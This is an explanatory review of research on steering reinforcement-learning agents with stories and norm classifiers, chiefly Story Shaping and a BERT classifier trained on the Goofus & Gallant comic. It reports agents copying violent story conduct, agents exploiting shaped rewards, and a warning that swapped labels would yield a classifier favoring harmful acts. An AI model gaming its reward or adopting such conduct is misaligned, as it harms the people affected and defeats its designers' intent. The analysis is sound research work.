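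Twenty-nine people learned which character they were looking for and read two transcripts, one from an agent trained on that character's story and one from an agent trained on another's. They picked the right transcript 58% of the time for the thief, 63% for the adventurer, 65% for the bum and 73% for the thug. They picked the wrong one between 12% and 24% of the time, and otherwise couldn't tell. Every agent reached the meadow in every test.

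The thug was the easiest to recognize, perhaps because few other characters hit a watchmaker on their way through town. The reward formula treats that blow exactly like a cup of coffee, as one more triple to match. Cui and colleagues went further in 2024 with a thief who murders a fisherman for a pearl and stabs a graveyard keeper before robbing the graves. Their list of rewarded events includes "hit_fisherman" and "hit_graveyard_keeper". (Another passage in the paper calls the rewards manually crafted, so it is unclear how much of the list a program extracted.)

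Story Shaping transmits whatever conduct the story depicts. It can serve as a normative prior only if someone supplies a normative story, and the method cannot check whether the story is normative. Riedl expected the rest of a culture's fiction to outnumber its stories about antiheroes, but when an agent learns from a single story, no other stories can offset a bad example.

Each agent also learns to play only one character. When Cui and colleagues gave their trained agents new roles and continued training them, most found no rewards beyond those of their old role and a small reward for reaching the exit. An agent that combined all four old policies with a new, untrained one did much better, but it still needed training on rewards for the new role.

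### Stories written by ChatGPT

Peng's team also tried having ChatGPT write the stories. For *9:05*, they gave it the opening scene and asked what the player would do before going to work. In one answer, the player showered, got dressed and had a cup of coffee, though the coffee doesn't exist in the game. For *Shopping*, ChatGPT suggested consulting a mall directory, which the game also lacks. The agents still completed every test game. A new group of 34 participants judged that agents with ChatGPT's stories had more common sense than agents without a story, by 71% to 14% in *9:05* and 63% to 25% in *Shopping*.

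The LIGHT runs are weaker evidence of tolerance because their prompt described the map's rooms, characters and objects. Another weakness appeared in these runs when the researchers asked ChatGPT to convert the adventurer's story into triples and it returned ⟨sword, in, Armory⟩, the sword's location before anyone touches it. If that triple were used as a reward, the agent would presumably receive it for walking into the armory and looking around.

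According to an appendix, the researchers left out the thug because ChatGPT would not write a violent story for him. Yet the results include a thug whom 65% of participants preferred to the agent without a story, and the paper doesn't explain who wrote the thug's story. ChatGPT's refusal was the only check on conduct in the process, and it wasn't very strict, since ChatGPT readily told the thief where to find the gold.

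The same reward can also help an agent learn faster when no norms are involved. In *Dialogue Shaping*, Zhou, Peng and Riedl (2023) had one ChatGPT session question another that knew how to win a game, including details such as needing a sword to kill the dragon. They used the answers as the target graph. In the first of three games, the agent learned the best route after about 10,000 training steps, compared with 90,000 without the added reward. The added reward and the game score favored the same actions, so their weights mattered less than they do when the story requires a detour.

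### Language models that write the reward

Newer language models can turn a description into a reward without any triples. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, divide these methods into those where the language model writes a program that computes the reward and those where it judges what the agent encounters. In the first group, Text2Reward turns a goal in ordinary English into Python code, and Eureka improves such code through repeated search, as *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In the second, Zheng's team had a language model label captions from the dungeon game NetHack while the agent trained, marking them as helpful or unhelpful for progress in the game rather than judging conduct. The model could label at most about 0.04% of what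 the agent encountered, so in some versions a smaller model learned from the labels and scored the rest.

At least one study still uses stories as input. Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a "story-to-reward generation task", though the agents they trained generate game content instead of playing games.

Some of this work restores the order of events that Story Shaping discarded. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model writes a small automaton that accepts only promising sequences of steps. The automaton gives the agent a memory of earlier steps, as Quixote's tree did. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, show why a reward needs such memory. GPT-4o wrote rewards for an agent that had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between the two. A reward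 based only on the present state and action cannot express this rule, because the right choice depends on what the agent carried last. Among the policies that completed the task, none trained on such rewards alternated perfectly, but 87.5% did when GPT-4o could write a separate reward for choosing subtasks, with the previous subtask as an input.

The instructions in Qian and colleagues' experiments state each preference explicitly, such as keeping away from a stool while carrying an egg. Stating preferences is more reliable than expecting a story to imply them, but it covers only the norms somebody has thought to write down.

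Even with better translation, agents still earn rewards in unintended ways. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot that is told to trot but may earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. They use a second model to analyze videos of the robot and suggest changes to the reward. People preferred the results in 51% to 63% of comparisons with other methods, a modest improvement at best. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out more generally that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

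Research that uses knowledge graphs to train language models to reason offers one safeguard. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) derives rewards from paths through a graph of known facts, and *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) rewards a model according to the share of the correct path's triples that appear in its reasoning. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) gives a bonus of this kind only when the final answer is right, and caps it at 0.8 so that correctness counts for more. Story Shaping's formula has neither restriction, so if the bonus is large enough, an agent could eat and shower but never get to work. Adding both restrictions would keep the agent from neglecting its task for the story bonus, but they wouldn't have saved the watchmaker, because the thug completed its task of reaching the meadow every time.

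A designer can now skip the reward. In *LLM-Based Authoring of Agent-Based Narratives through Scene Descriptions* (2025), language models turn a scene description directly into actions for the characters. Speed is still an obstacle in real-time games, which is one reason to keep training policies with rewards. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) measured 43.7 milliseconds per decision for a small language model, but a game has only 16 to 33 milliseconds for each frame.

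## Training a classifier on the comic strip Goofus & Gallant

Quixote and Story Shaping both reward an agent for doing what happens in a story, so neither can teach it that an action is wrong. In 2019 Frazier and colleagues tried another approach. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, to read a sentence about someone's behavior and decide whether the behavior is normative. A plot graph covers only one errand, whereas a classifier will give a verdict on any sentence, including one about an errand that no story describes. (Whether the verdict is any good is another matter.)

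Training a classifier takes many labeled examples of both acceptable and unacceptable behavior, but stories contain few such labels. Many narrative theorists argue that all stories carry norms, as *Lessons Without Borders* (2026) notes, but authors rarely state them. A novelist can write that a man read his wife's letters and trust the reader to disapprove. A program that lacks the norm against doing so can't learn it from that sentence. The program could copy the protagonist, who often embodies a culture's virtues, but it would first have to identify the protagonist, and the approach would fail badly with one like Robin Hood, who steals.

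*Goofus & Gallant* is a monthly comic strip in *Highlights*, an American children's magazine, that shows two boys in the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each boy's name works as the label for his behavior, and researchers don't have to pay anyone to supply one.

The text of the panels from 1995 to 2017 gave Frazier and colleagues 1,387 sentences. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns such as "he" or "they", since otherwise the classifier could get a perfect score by looking for the word "Gallant". They used half of the sentences, about 700, for training and the other half for testing.

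### From a sentence to two scores

The team compared four kinds of classifier. The BiLSTM reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The DPCNN looks for patterns in short stretches of text and combines them over 15 layers. Other researchers had developed this design to tell positive text from negative. BERT and XLNet are language models already trained on large amounts of general text. The vector they give a word depends on the words around it, so "took" has a different vector in "he took the blame" than in "he took the bike". Frazier and colleagues thought this was particularly important for norms, because the same action can mean different things in different situations.

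BERT, which did best, takes in one sentence at a time, such as "He finished his chores before playing." It puts a special marker in front of the sentence and passes everything through a stack of layers, in which the marker's vector gradually absorbs information from all the words. A final layer turns that vector, $h$, into two numbers:

$$\langle L_{\text{norm}},\, L_{\neg\text{norm}} \rangle = Wh + b$$

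Here $W$ and $b$ are weights that the classifier learns. The two outputs are *logits*, which are raw scores that can take any value, positive or negative. The first is the score for "normative" and the second the score for "non-normative", and the larger one decides the verdict. To get a probability, the classifier compares them:

$$P(\text{norm}) = \frac{e^{L_{\text{norm}}}}{e^{L_{\text{norm}}} + e^{L_{\neg\text{norm}}}}$$

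Logits of 2.0 and -1.0 give a 95% probability that the sentence is normative, while logits of 0.3 and 0.1 give only 55%, but the classifier labels the sentence normative in both cases.

The team fine-tuned BERT, which means they continued training it on a small, specialized dataset. For each sentence in the training half, the procedure compared BERT's predicted probabilities with the true label and adjusted the weights to make that label more likely. Performance peaked after six passes through the data.

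The training labels record only which boy did something, not how bad it was. A high $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$ therefore means that a sentence closely resembles the sentences about Goofus. A sentence about leaving a wet towel on the floor could easily score higher than one about arson, because wet towels are closer to the strip's usual subject matter. This matters when someone uses the scores to steer an agent.

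### How well the classifiers recover the labels

| Classifier | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 0.818 |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 0.702 |
| People | 81.8% | 0.277 (as printed) |
| DPCNN | 75.4% | 0.538 |
| BiLSTM | 68.7% | 0.417 |
| BERT, before fine-tuning | 61.4% | 0.267 |
| XLNet, before fine-tuning | 60.6% | 0.214 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from -1 to 1. A classifier that always guesses the same label scores 0, even when one label is much more common than the other. This property hardly matters for this test, since the reported scores imply that about 51% of the test sentences belong to Gallant.

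Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy by 29 points, but the starting figure is weak evidence of what BERT knew beforehand, because an off-the-shelf BERT has no final layer for norms and such a layer normally starts with random weights. The comparison with the DPCNN is better evidence. Both models learned from the same 700 sentences, and BERT scored 15 points higher, presumably because of the general text it had seen earlier. So the strip probably teaches BERT mostly which of the many distinctions it can already make is relevant to this task, rather than what chores or apologies are.

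Pleasant language alone doesn't explain the classifier's accuracy. Al Nahian and colleagues checked this in their 2025 paper on the corpus by running a ready-made sentiment classifier on the sentences. It got 62.5% right, compared with 94.1% for a new BERT trained on 832 sentences and tested on the other 555. Narrower cues could still help, such as the word "please" appearing more often in Gallant's sentences, but neither paper tests for those.

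### What beating people means here

The fine-tuned BERT scored nine points higher than the 20 human participants. Answers counted as correct if they matched the strip, and BERT had been trained on about 700 of the strip's verdicts, while the participants had only their own upbringing to rely on. The result shows that BERT is good at predicting the judgments of *Highlights*, but not that it judges behavior better than the participants, who may well have been right where they disagreed with the magazine.

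The participants may also have judged whether the behavior was typical, although the strip is about whether it is acceptable. They followed the team's procedure for labeling other texts, which asked people to consider whether the behavior would be surprising. Very good behavior can be surprising too, and a boy who volunteers to wash the dishes might surprise his parents.

The errors only partly fit this explanation. People's precision was 92.5%, so when they called a sentence normative, it was almost always about Gallant. Their recall was 76.8%, so they did not call nearly a quarter of Gallant's actions normative. Some of them may have found Gallant surprisingly good, which would explain the low recall, but then they should also have accepted much of Goofus's behavior as unsurprising, and they rarely did.

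The MCC of 0.277 printed for people is almost certainly a mistake. It would put them level with BERT before fine-tuning, which doesn't fit their other scores. The coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of Gallant and Goofus sentences that people judged correctly, $FP$ is the number of Goofus sentences they approved of, and $FN$ is the number of Gallant sentences they rejected. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine all four. For every 1,000 sentences, people must have approved of 475 by Gallant and 39 by Goofus, and rejected 143 by Gallant and 343 by Goofus. This gives an MCC of about 0.65, between the DPCNN and XLNet. The same calculation for the fine-tuned BERT comes within 0.001 of its printed value, so the method seems to work. The odd figure appears in the 2019 preprint and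 again in the version that Frazier and colleagues published at a conference in 2020.

These counts also imply that about 62% of the sentences the participants judged were Gallant's, compared with 51% of those the models judged. The participants therefore probably saw a different selection of sentences, so the nine-point gap is not a like-for-like comparison.

In a later study, *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) had workers judge comics without knowing which boy they were looking at. The team dropped annotations where the workers' consensus didn't match the strip, which reduced the total from 900 to 772. This 14% loss gives a second estimate of how often people disagree with the strip, and it is close to the 18% of sentences that the earlier participants got wrong.

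People agree much less about *why* Goofus is wrong. In the same study, participants read a description of a comic and picked the principle involved from a list of 13, such as patience or caution. The researchers had formed these categories by grouping other workers' free-text answers. Participants' first choice matched the assigned category 14% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing and 32% for a trained model. None of the 25 people who saw the comic about cleanliness put cleanliness first. The study used only one comic per principle, so a few badly chosen examples could explain much of this. For their 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues had three workers label each comic from a list of 27 values, but the answers varied so much that they gave the job to the language model GPT-4o. Reviewers then accepted at least one of its two suggestions for 93% of a sample of 100 comics.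 This doesn't show that people agreed, because accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than coming up with the same one.

Some sentences are hard to label because they contain two things to judge. The 2025 paper gives the example of a boy who tells his father, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera is bad and owning up is good, but each sentence in the corpus gets only one label. Other sentences leave out relevant facts. Taking the last cookie is fine if everyone else has had one, but a classifier that reads a single sentence lacks that information. Frazier and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that it is especially serious for agents that carry out long sequences of actions.

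### Could the panels of one comic end up on both sides?

Frazier and colleagues give the proportions of the split between training and test data but no rule for keeping related panels together. If they divided the sentences at random, about half of all matching pairs had one panel in the training set and the other in the test set, which would make the test less reliable.

Splitting related panels between the training and test halves could raise or lower the score. If the training half contains "He leaves his bike in the driveway" and the test half contains "He puts his bike in the garage," a classifier that goes by topic will have learned to associate bikes with bad behavior and will mislabel Gallant's sentence. But the strip has more than one pair a month, since the 819 images that the group later collected from 2001 to 2017 average about four per issue. If two Gallant panels from the same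 issue are about the same lesson and land in different halves, the training panel can help the classifier label the test panel correctly.

In 2025 Al Nahian and colleagues also trained and tested BERT on only the sentences that came with images. Its accuracy was 72.9%, about 18 points lower than in 2019, even though the subset has 655 training sentences, nearly as many as before. The test set was small (the paper lists 164 items, though the scores fit 155 better), but sampling error at that size is about 7 points either way, too little to explain the gap. Adding the images raised accuracy to 76.8%.

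The team doesn't explain the difference. The subset leaves out sentences from before 2001, which may matter a little, and the team may have handled related panels differently. Someone could easily settle the question by rerunning the test with each issue of the magazine kept on one side of the split. Until then, it seems safer to treat 91% and 94% as the top of a range that may start in the seventies.

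### American norms for children

The classifier learns the norms that one American magazine has taught children since 1995. The researchers group 130 of the 772 comics in the 2022 dataset under friendliness and 85 under cleanliness, but only 38 under obeying the law. An agent deciding whether to steal medicine would therefore rely on a classifier trained on more than twice as many comics about cleanliness as about obeying the law.

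Some of the norms are also wrong for adults. The examples of social principles that Al Nahian and colleagues gave workers included listening to one's parents and not talking to strangers. Both are sensible for an eight-year-old, but a shop assistant has to talk to strangers. The strip rarely if ever deals with racial or other prejudice, so the classifier learns little about some of the most important norms that adults argue about.

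The classifier's judgments also depend on when its training strips were published. Julie Beck read decades of the strip for a 2023 article, excerpted on Bunk, and found that its lessons changed with adults' expectations of children. In the 1950s, Goofus cried when he got hurt and Gallant held back his tears. In strips from 2000 onward, Gallant is the one who shows his feelings. A classifier trained on the older strips could therefore judge the same crying boy in the opposite way from one trained on recent strips. The corpus starts in 1995, which avoids that mistake, but it ends in 2017 and so misses later changes in conventions.

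Frazier and colleagues reply that the method is not tied to American norms, because anyone with labeled stories from another society could retrain the models on them. This is true, but such labels would be hard to get. Few societies are likely to have a monthly comic in which one boy is always right and the other always wrong. A fable with a moral comes close, but the moral applies to the whole story, and a classifier like this one needs a label for every sentence.

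No one seems to have trained a similar classifier on another society's stories so far. Recent cross-cultural work tests existing language models instead. In *Lessons Without Borders*, readers described the morals of stories from their own cultures. The study measures how much readers within a group agree, how much groups differ, and whether language models reproduce the same pattern. A story's lesson may depend on who is reading it, so anyone who labels foreign stories would need to choose the readers carefully too.

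*Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) uses proverbs to study how language models construct stories across languages. Its premise is that many cultures share the same moral wisdom but express it differently. If so, a classifier trained on American sentences might mostly need to learn new wording for other cultures. The paper also cites folktale research that found systematic regional differences in how societies express moral values and social roles. But where two societies disagree about an action, the classifier would also need new labels.

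### Getting labels from people instead

Other researchers have produced labeled stories by asking people to write or judge them. For *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), each crowdworker picked one of three rules of conduct and wrote a seven-sentence story around it. The first three sentences give the norm, the situation and what the character wants. The other four describe a moral action and its consequence, then an immoral action and its consequence. Both actions have to achieve the character's goal. For example, a man who wants to tire out his dog can walk her for an hour on a leash or let her run loose. The writer's instructions determine each action's label, so nobody has to judge the action afterward. The team kept 12,000 of about 14,000 stories, and those 12,000 later became part of the training data for Delphi, a broader model of moral judgment.

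Emelin's team looked for shortcuts much more carefully than anyone has with *Goofus & Gallant*. They told the writers to avoid loaded words such as "steal", and they kept the moral and immoral versions of each story on the same side of the split. They also built three difficult test sets: one with unfamiliar norms, one with actions that lack the words that most often give the answer away, and one with pairs of actions worded very similarly. Given only the action, as in the *Goofus & Gallant* test, a model similar to BERT got 84%, 79% and 80% right on the three sets. Adding the norm, situation and goal raised this to between 90% and 93%.

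Accuracy reached 99% when the consequence was added as well, but writers tended to give good actions happy outcomes and bad actions unhappy ones, so the model only had to recognize a happy ending. A project published by AI Safety Fundamentals (2024) found similar weaknesses in ethics classifiers. Changing as few as three to five words of a situation, in a way that should have reversed the verdict, cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.8% to as low as 51%, which is about chance. Nobody appears to have run that test on the comic strip classifier, though the strip's pairs of panels would make it fairly easy to set up.

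The labels in *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) come from commenters' votes on 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other person, everyone or nobody, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, a man closes the door on a salesman before the salesman can speak, and all seven voters blame the salesman, though Gallant probably wouldn't do what the man did.

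Lourie and colleagues chose real anecdotes partly because they think fiction and published nonfiction misrepresent the situations people encounter. Riedl raised a similar doubt about stories, though forum posts have their own bias toward incidents worth arguing about. Lourie and colleagues also kept the full count of votes instead of only the winner, because many cases are divisive. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier can't represent this division, because a 50% chance that a sentence is normative could mean either that people are evenly divided or that the classifier is uncertain. Lourie and colleagues' model distinguishes these cases by predicting a range of possible vote shares. A narrow range around 50% indicates high confidence that people will disagree, and a wide range indicates uncertainty about how they will vote.

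The anecdotes were hard for the models of 2020. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best model scored about 0.31 at predicting the winning verdict and people scored 0.49. The team estimated that even an ideal predictor would reach only 0.71 because voters disagree so much. In a second part of the dataset, the task is to pick the less ethical of two short actions taken from the anecdotes. The best model scored 0.78 on this task, close to people's 0.80. Lourie and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from following a complicated story rather than from the basic ethical judgments. This is fairly encouraging for a classifier that reads one short sentence at a time, but it also suggests that success on such sentences is weak evidence of success on longer stories. The comparisons of actions also provide information that the comic strip lacks about how bad one action is relative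 to another.

### Swapping the labels

Frazier and colleagues warn that someone could swap the positive and negative labels and train a model that favors bad conduct. Such a model could push a text generator toward trolling or a robot toward harmful actions. It would be just as accurate as the original, because it still has to tell Goofus's behavior from Gallant's. Anyone who has the finished classifier can get the same result without retraining by exchanging its two logits.

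The proposed remedy for swapped labels is to use the prior alongside human demonstrations, with the idea that more demonstrations of good behavior might correct an agent before it settles on a policy. That would help if someone had swapped the labels by accident, but a person who did so on purpose has no reason to provide the demonstrations.

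## Combining the classifier with task reward in reinforcement learning

Frazier and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their comic-strip classifier could steer a reinforcement-learning agent, but didn't test the idea. Al Nahian and colleagues tested it in 2021. They used scores from the fine-tuned BERT, which they call GG after *Goofus & Gallant*, to guide agents in three small text games written for the purpose. The games differ in how much an agent loses by behaving well.

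### Three text games

In *Playground World*, the agent can behave well without giving up task reward. It plays a member of a sports team who has to pick up his gear in the locker room, put it on, join the team meeting and go out to the playground. Joining the meeting earns a large reward and the other steps earn small ones. Along the way, the agent can help teammates, pay attention in the meeting, interrupt people or make fun of them, but none of this is needed to win. The setting resembles the comic strip, so the situations should be similar to those in the classifier's training data.

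In *Superhero World*, the hero has to find out about a bank robbery and then stop it. He can beat the informant and shoot the robber, or he can do the informant a favor, ask about the robbery and talk the robber into surrendering. The violent route is shorter. Either way, he earns a small reward for each half of the job and another of the same size for finishing. He fails if he goes to the wrong bank or lets the robber escape.

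In *Clerk World*, the agent works in a post office with ten forms scattered around it. It earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing. It can also "aid" or "ask" the customers and a coworker, but each time it does, one randomly chosen form stops giving a reward. This loss represents the time the agent spent away from its work. No action in the game is clearly bad, so the game tests whether the agent will give up reward to help somebody.

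The agents recognize a situation by the name of the room and the people and objects in it, and they pick from a list of commands the game will accept, so they don't have to learn to read.

### What the classifier reads

GG learned from sentences such as "He finished his chores before playing", so a bare command like "eat carrot" gives it little information. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore gave each of 50 people on Mechanical Turk a role, a setting and an action, and asked them to write a phrase about how someone in that role would do it. For a shopper in a grocery aisle with a mouse on the floor, "eat carrot" became "He ate the carrot but it was gross."

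The team kept three descriptions for each action, and the program picks one at random at every step. The researchers didn't write the descriptions themselves because their wording might have decided the result. The drawback is that the same command can score high at one step and low at the next, and the classifier misjudges some of the descriptions.

GG had no further training on any of this, so every experiment is a case of zero-shot transfer.

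### Changing the reward: GG-pos and GG-mix

All the agents use the actor-critic method. The baseline learns from the game's reward alone. GG-pos multiplies that reward by the classifier's score for "normative":

$$R = R_{\text{env}} \times L_{\text{norm}}$$

GG-mix multiplies it by the *margin*, the difference between the classifier's two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{env}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

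In an invented example, the superhero can stop the robbery by shooting at step 3 or by persuasion at step 5, and earns 1 point either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, shooting is worth 0.81 points and persuasion 0.66, so the baseline agent shoots. The classifier gives shooting logits of 0.5 for normative and 1.5 for non-normative, and gives persuasion the reverse. Under GG-pos, shooting is worth 0.41 and persuasion 0.98. Under GG-mix, shooting is punished with a value of -0.81, while persuasion is still worth 0.66. Persuasion is therefore the better choice under both rules.

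GG-pos has a flaw that GG-mix avoids. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the difference between its logits, so logits of 2 and -1 and logits of -1 and -4 both give a 95% chance that the action is normative. Yet GG-pos doubles the reward in the first case and makes it negative in the second.

Multiplication causes a more serious problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Under both formulas as printed, an action that earns no task reward gets a combined reward of zero, however the classifier rates it. Helping a customer in Clerk World earns no task reward, so it earns nothing under GG-pos or GG-mix either, and the agent still loses a form. An insult that earns no task reward likewise goes unpunished.

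The medicine thief in Riedl and Harrison's example would score well under GG-mix. He earns 100 points for getting home, which GG-mix multiplies by the classifier's score for going home, regardless of how he got the medicine. The theft itself earns -1, like every other action. If its margin is -3, GG-mix turns that into a reward of 3, while standing in line, with a margin of 2, earns -2 instead of -1. The three text games mostly avoid this problem because, as the paper describes them, their rewards are positive or zero.

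Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, also multiply the task reward by a measure of good conduct, but they repair both parts of the thief's case. Their agent has a *reputation* $w$ between 0 and 1. It falls when the agent breaks a norm and recovers over the next several steps. The agent receives

$$R = \begin{cases} w\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ (2-w)\,r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

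where $r$ is the task reward. A bad reputation therefore shrinks gains and enlarges losses. Because it lasts, a violation on an unpaid step also reduces whatever the agent earns soon afterward. The agent's state has to include its reputation, for much the same reason that Quixote's had to include a position in the story.

In a test on a small grid, the agent could reach a goal worth 100 points by cutting across a lawn or walking around it. Walking around was worth 67 points after discounting. The route across the lawn that offended most was worth 86 when a ruined reputation took four steps to recover and -8 when it took nine. A second route across the lawn was worth 73 with an eight-step recovery and 27 with a nine-step recovery, so walking around became the best choice only at nine steps. The designer therefore still has to tune the recovery time, although it is easier to interpret than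 a penalty in points. Because $w$ never exceeds 1, the rule gives no bonus for helping. At most, a norm model could treat ignoring someone in need as a violation.

### Changing the choice: GG-shaped

GG-shaped leaves the reward alone. The actor network gives each available action a logit, and GG-shaped multiplies it by the classifier's margin for that action:

$$L'_{a} = L_{a} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

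The agent then turns the new logits into probabilities and draws an action. Here is an invented case from the post office, with only two actions available:

| Action | Actor's logit | Margin | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stamp | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| aid | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 38% | 62% |

The agent's preference flips, so it will probably help the customer even though helping brings no reward. The zero-reward problem doesn't arise because the classifier acts on the agent's choice of action, not on the reward.

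The formula has its own weakness when logits are negative, which the paper doesn't discuss either. Suppose the actor's logits are -1.0 for stamping and -1.5 for aiding. They still differ by 0.5, so the actor's policy is still 62% to 38%. Multiplying by the same margins gives -0.5 and -3.0, so the agent stamps the form 92% of the time. Aiding becomes less likely because the classifier gave it the larger margin. The result is worse when the logit and margin are both negative. An action that is useless for the task (a logit of -2) and rude (a margin of -1.5) gets a new logit of +3 and may well become the most likely action.

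Whether the advice works as intended thus depends on where the actor's logits happen to lie, which nothing in ordinary training pins down. The original version of policy shaping doesn't have this problem. When Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed it in *Policy Shaping*, in 2013, they multiplied probabilities:

$$\pi \propto \pi_R \times \pi_F$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy the agent has learned from reward and $\pi_F$ is a policy derived from a human teacher's feedback. Probabilities are never negative, so approval can only make an action more likely. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits. If the two margins in the post office example served as the logits of $\pi_F$, the sums would be 1.5 for stamping and 2.5 for aiding, and the agent would aid 73% of the time. With the actor's negative logits, the sums would be -0.5 and 0.5, and the agent would still aid 73% of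 the time.

With addition, however, fixed advice matters less as training makes the actor more confident and its logits move apart. With logits of 10 and 5, the sums are 10.5 and 7, and the agent stamps 97% of the time. GG-shaped multiplies instead, which turns the same logits into 5 and 10, so the agent helps 99% of the time. When the logits are positive, GG-shaped can keep its influence over a confident agent, which may explain GG-shaped's behavior in Clerk World.

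Griffith and colleagues could accept advice that fades, because their teacher and their reward had the same goal. The teacher was a program that labeled moves "right" or "wrong" in tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where "right" meant good for the score. They also allowed for mistakes. If a teacher is right with probability $C$, and an action has collected $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the chance that the action is best is

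$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

before taking into account the labels on other actions. With $C = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 2$, this is 94%. With $C = 0.55$, which is barely better than guessing, it is only 60%. GG-shaped has no such discount for an unreliable adviser and takes the classifier's scores at face value.

In the 2013 experiments, policy shaping clearly beat reward shaping when the feedback was perfect. When about half of the moves received feedback and 80% of that feedback was correct, policy shaping did better in Frogger, but reward shaping did slightly better in Pac-Man.

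Using the technique with actor-critic learning raises another difficulty. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) explains that policy-gradient methods, which include actor-critic training, require the agent to draw its actions from the policy it is learning. GG-shaped draws them from the re-ranked policy, so training updates that use the actor's original probabilities break this requirement. Using the re-ranked probabilities satisfies it, but the agent can then learn to counteract the advice, since its reward still comes only from the task. For example, if the actor raises its logit for stamping to 6 and lowers the one for aiding to 0, the re-ranked logits are 3 and 0, and it stamps 95% of the time. The 2021 paper doesn't make clear which probabilities its updates use. *The Actor-Advisor* proposes an architecture that lets an outside policy influence the agent without harming convergence.

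Al Nahian and colleagues also write that scaling the classifier's output would adjust how strongly GG-shaped favors normative actions. Under the printed formula, scaling mainly changes how random the agent is. Doubling both margins in the table raises the chance of helping from 62% to 73%, and halving them lowers it to 56%. Shrinking them to zero lowers it only to 50%, so no positive scale restores the actor's original preference for stamping.

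### What the agents did

The team trained each agent five times in each game and averaged the results. A run lasted 4,000 episodes in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World.

| Game | Task score | Normative actions |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Every agent reached the maximum | About 40% for GG-pos and GG-shaped; the baseline learned to skip them |
| Superhero | Every agent reached the maximum | Nearly all for GG-pos and GG-mix; over half for GG-shaped, but inconsistently; the baseline favored violence |
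| Clerk | Highest for the baseline; GG-shaped got about 40% of the best observed | Almost none for the baseline, GG-pos and GG-mix; many more for GG-shaped |

Superhero World gives the clearest positive result. A classifier trained on a comic strip about two boys, with no examples from the game, steered agents away from beating and shooting people, and the agents still stopped the robbery. Multiplying the reward suits this game because the hero can complete each half of the task in a normative or a non-normative way, so the same action can both earn the reward and be judged by the classifier.

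GG-shaped did worse there. The team attributes this to misclassified descriptions, which raised an action's ranking at one step and lowered it at the next. GG-shaped applies each classification immediately. GG-pos and GG-mix use the same descriptions but learn from rewards over many episodes, so some of the noise averages out.

In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix ignored the customers, as the formulas predict. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute this to something else, that the normative reward "added" to the task reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. But the paper's formulas multiply the two rewards. As printed, they give no bonus for helping, so a small bonus can't explain the result.

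The Playground result is harder to explain with the printed formula. Helping a teammate earns no task reward there either, so the formula gives it no reward under GG-pos. But GG-pos chose normative actions about 40% of the time, whereas the baseline learned not to. The code may differ from the formula, or the multiplication may have affected training indirectly. The paper doesn't give enough detail to determine the cause.

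GG-shaped was the only agent that helped people in the post office when doing so put it at a real disadvantage. The team reports that it took normative actions at two to six times the rate of the other agents throughout training. They think this could be useful when an agent has to behave well while still learning, as an apprentice does.

The agent's score was about 60% below the best score, and it isn't clear that all of this loss came from helping customers. Some of it may have come from re-ranking that only made the agent worse at its task. On average, the classifier rated walking in each compass direction as slightly more non-normative than normative, and the clerk has to walk a lot to find ten forms. According to the caption of one of the paper's graphs, a late drop in task reward also did not come with an increase in normative actions.

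### How the team counted normative actions

The agents learn from different rewards, so comparing those rewards would say little about behavior. The team instead sorted actions into two groups and calculated

$$\frac{n_{\text{norm}}}{n_{\text{norm}} + n_{\text{task}}}$$

where $n_{\text{task}}$ counts the agent's task-oriented actions and $n_{\text{norm}}$ its normative ones. An action is task-oriented if it belongs to the smallest set that completes the game. In Clerk World, these are moving, taking forms and stamping them. If the shortest route through Playground World took nine actions, a share of 40% would mean six normative actions on top of those nine. The agents never had access to these labels.

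The paper's definition of "normative" is a problem because it covers every available action that is not on the shortest route and does not lose the game. Read literally, this includes interrupting a teammate and making fun of people, as well as waiting and looking around. The paper says that the team labeled only a subset of the actions, so they may have left out the obviously rude ones, but the definition does not exclude them.

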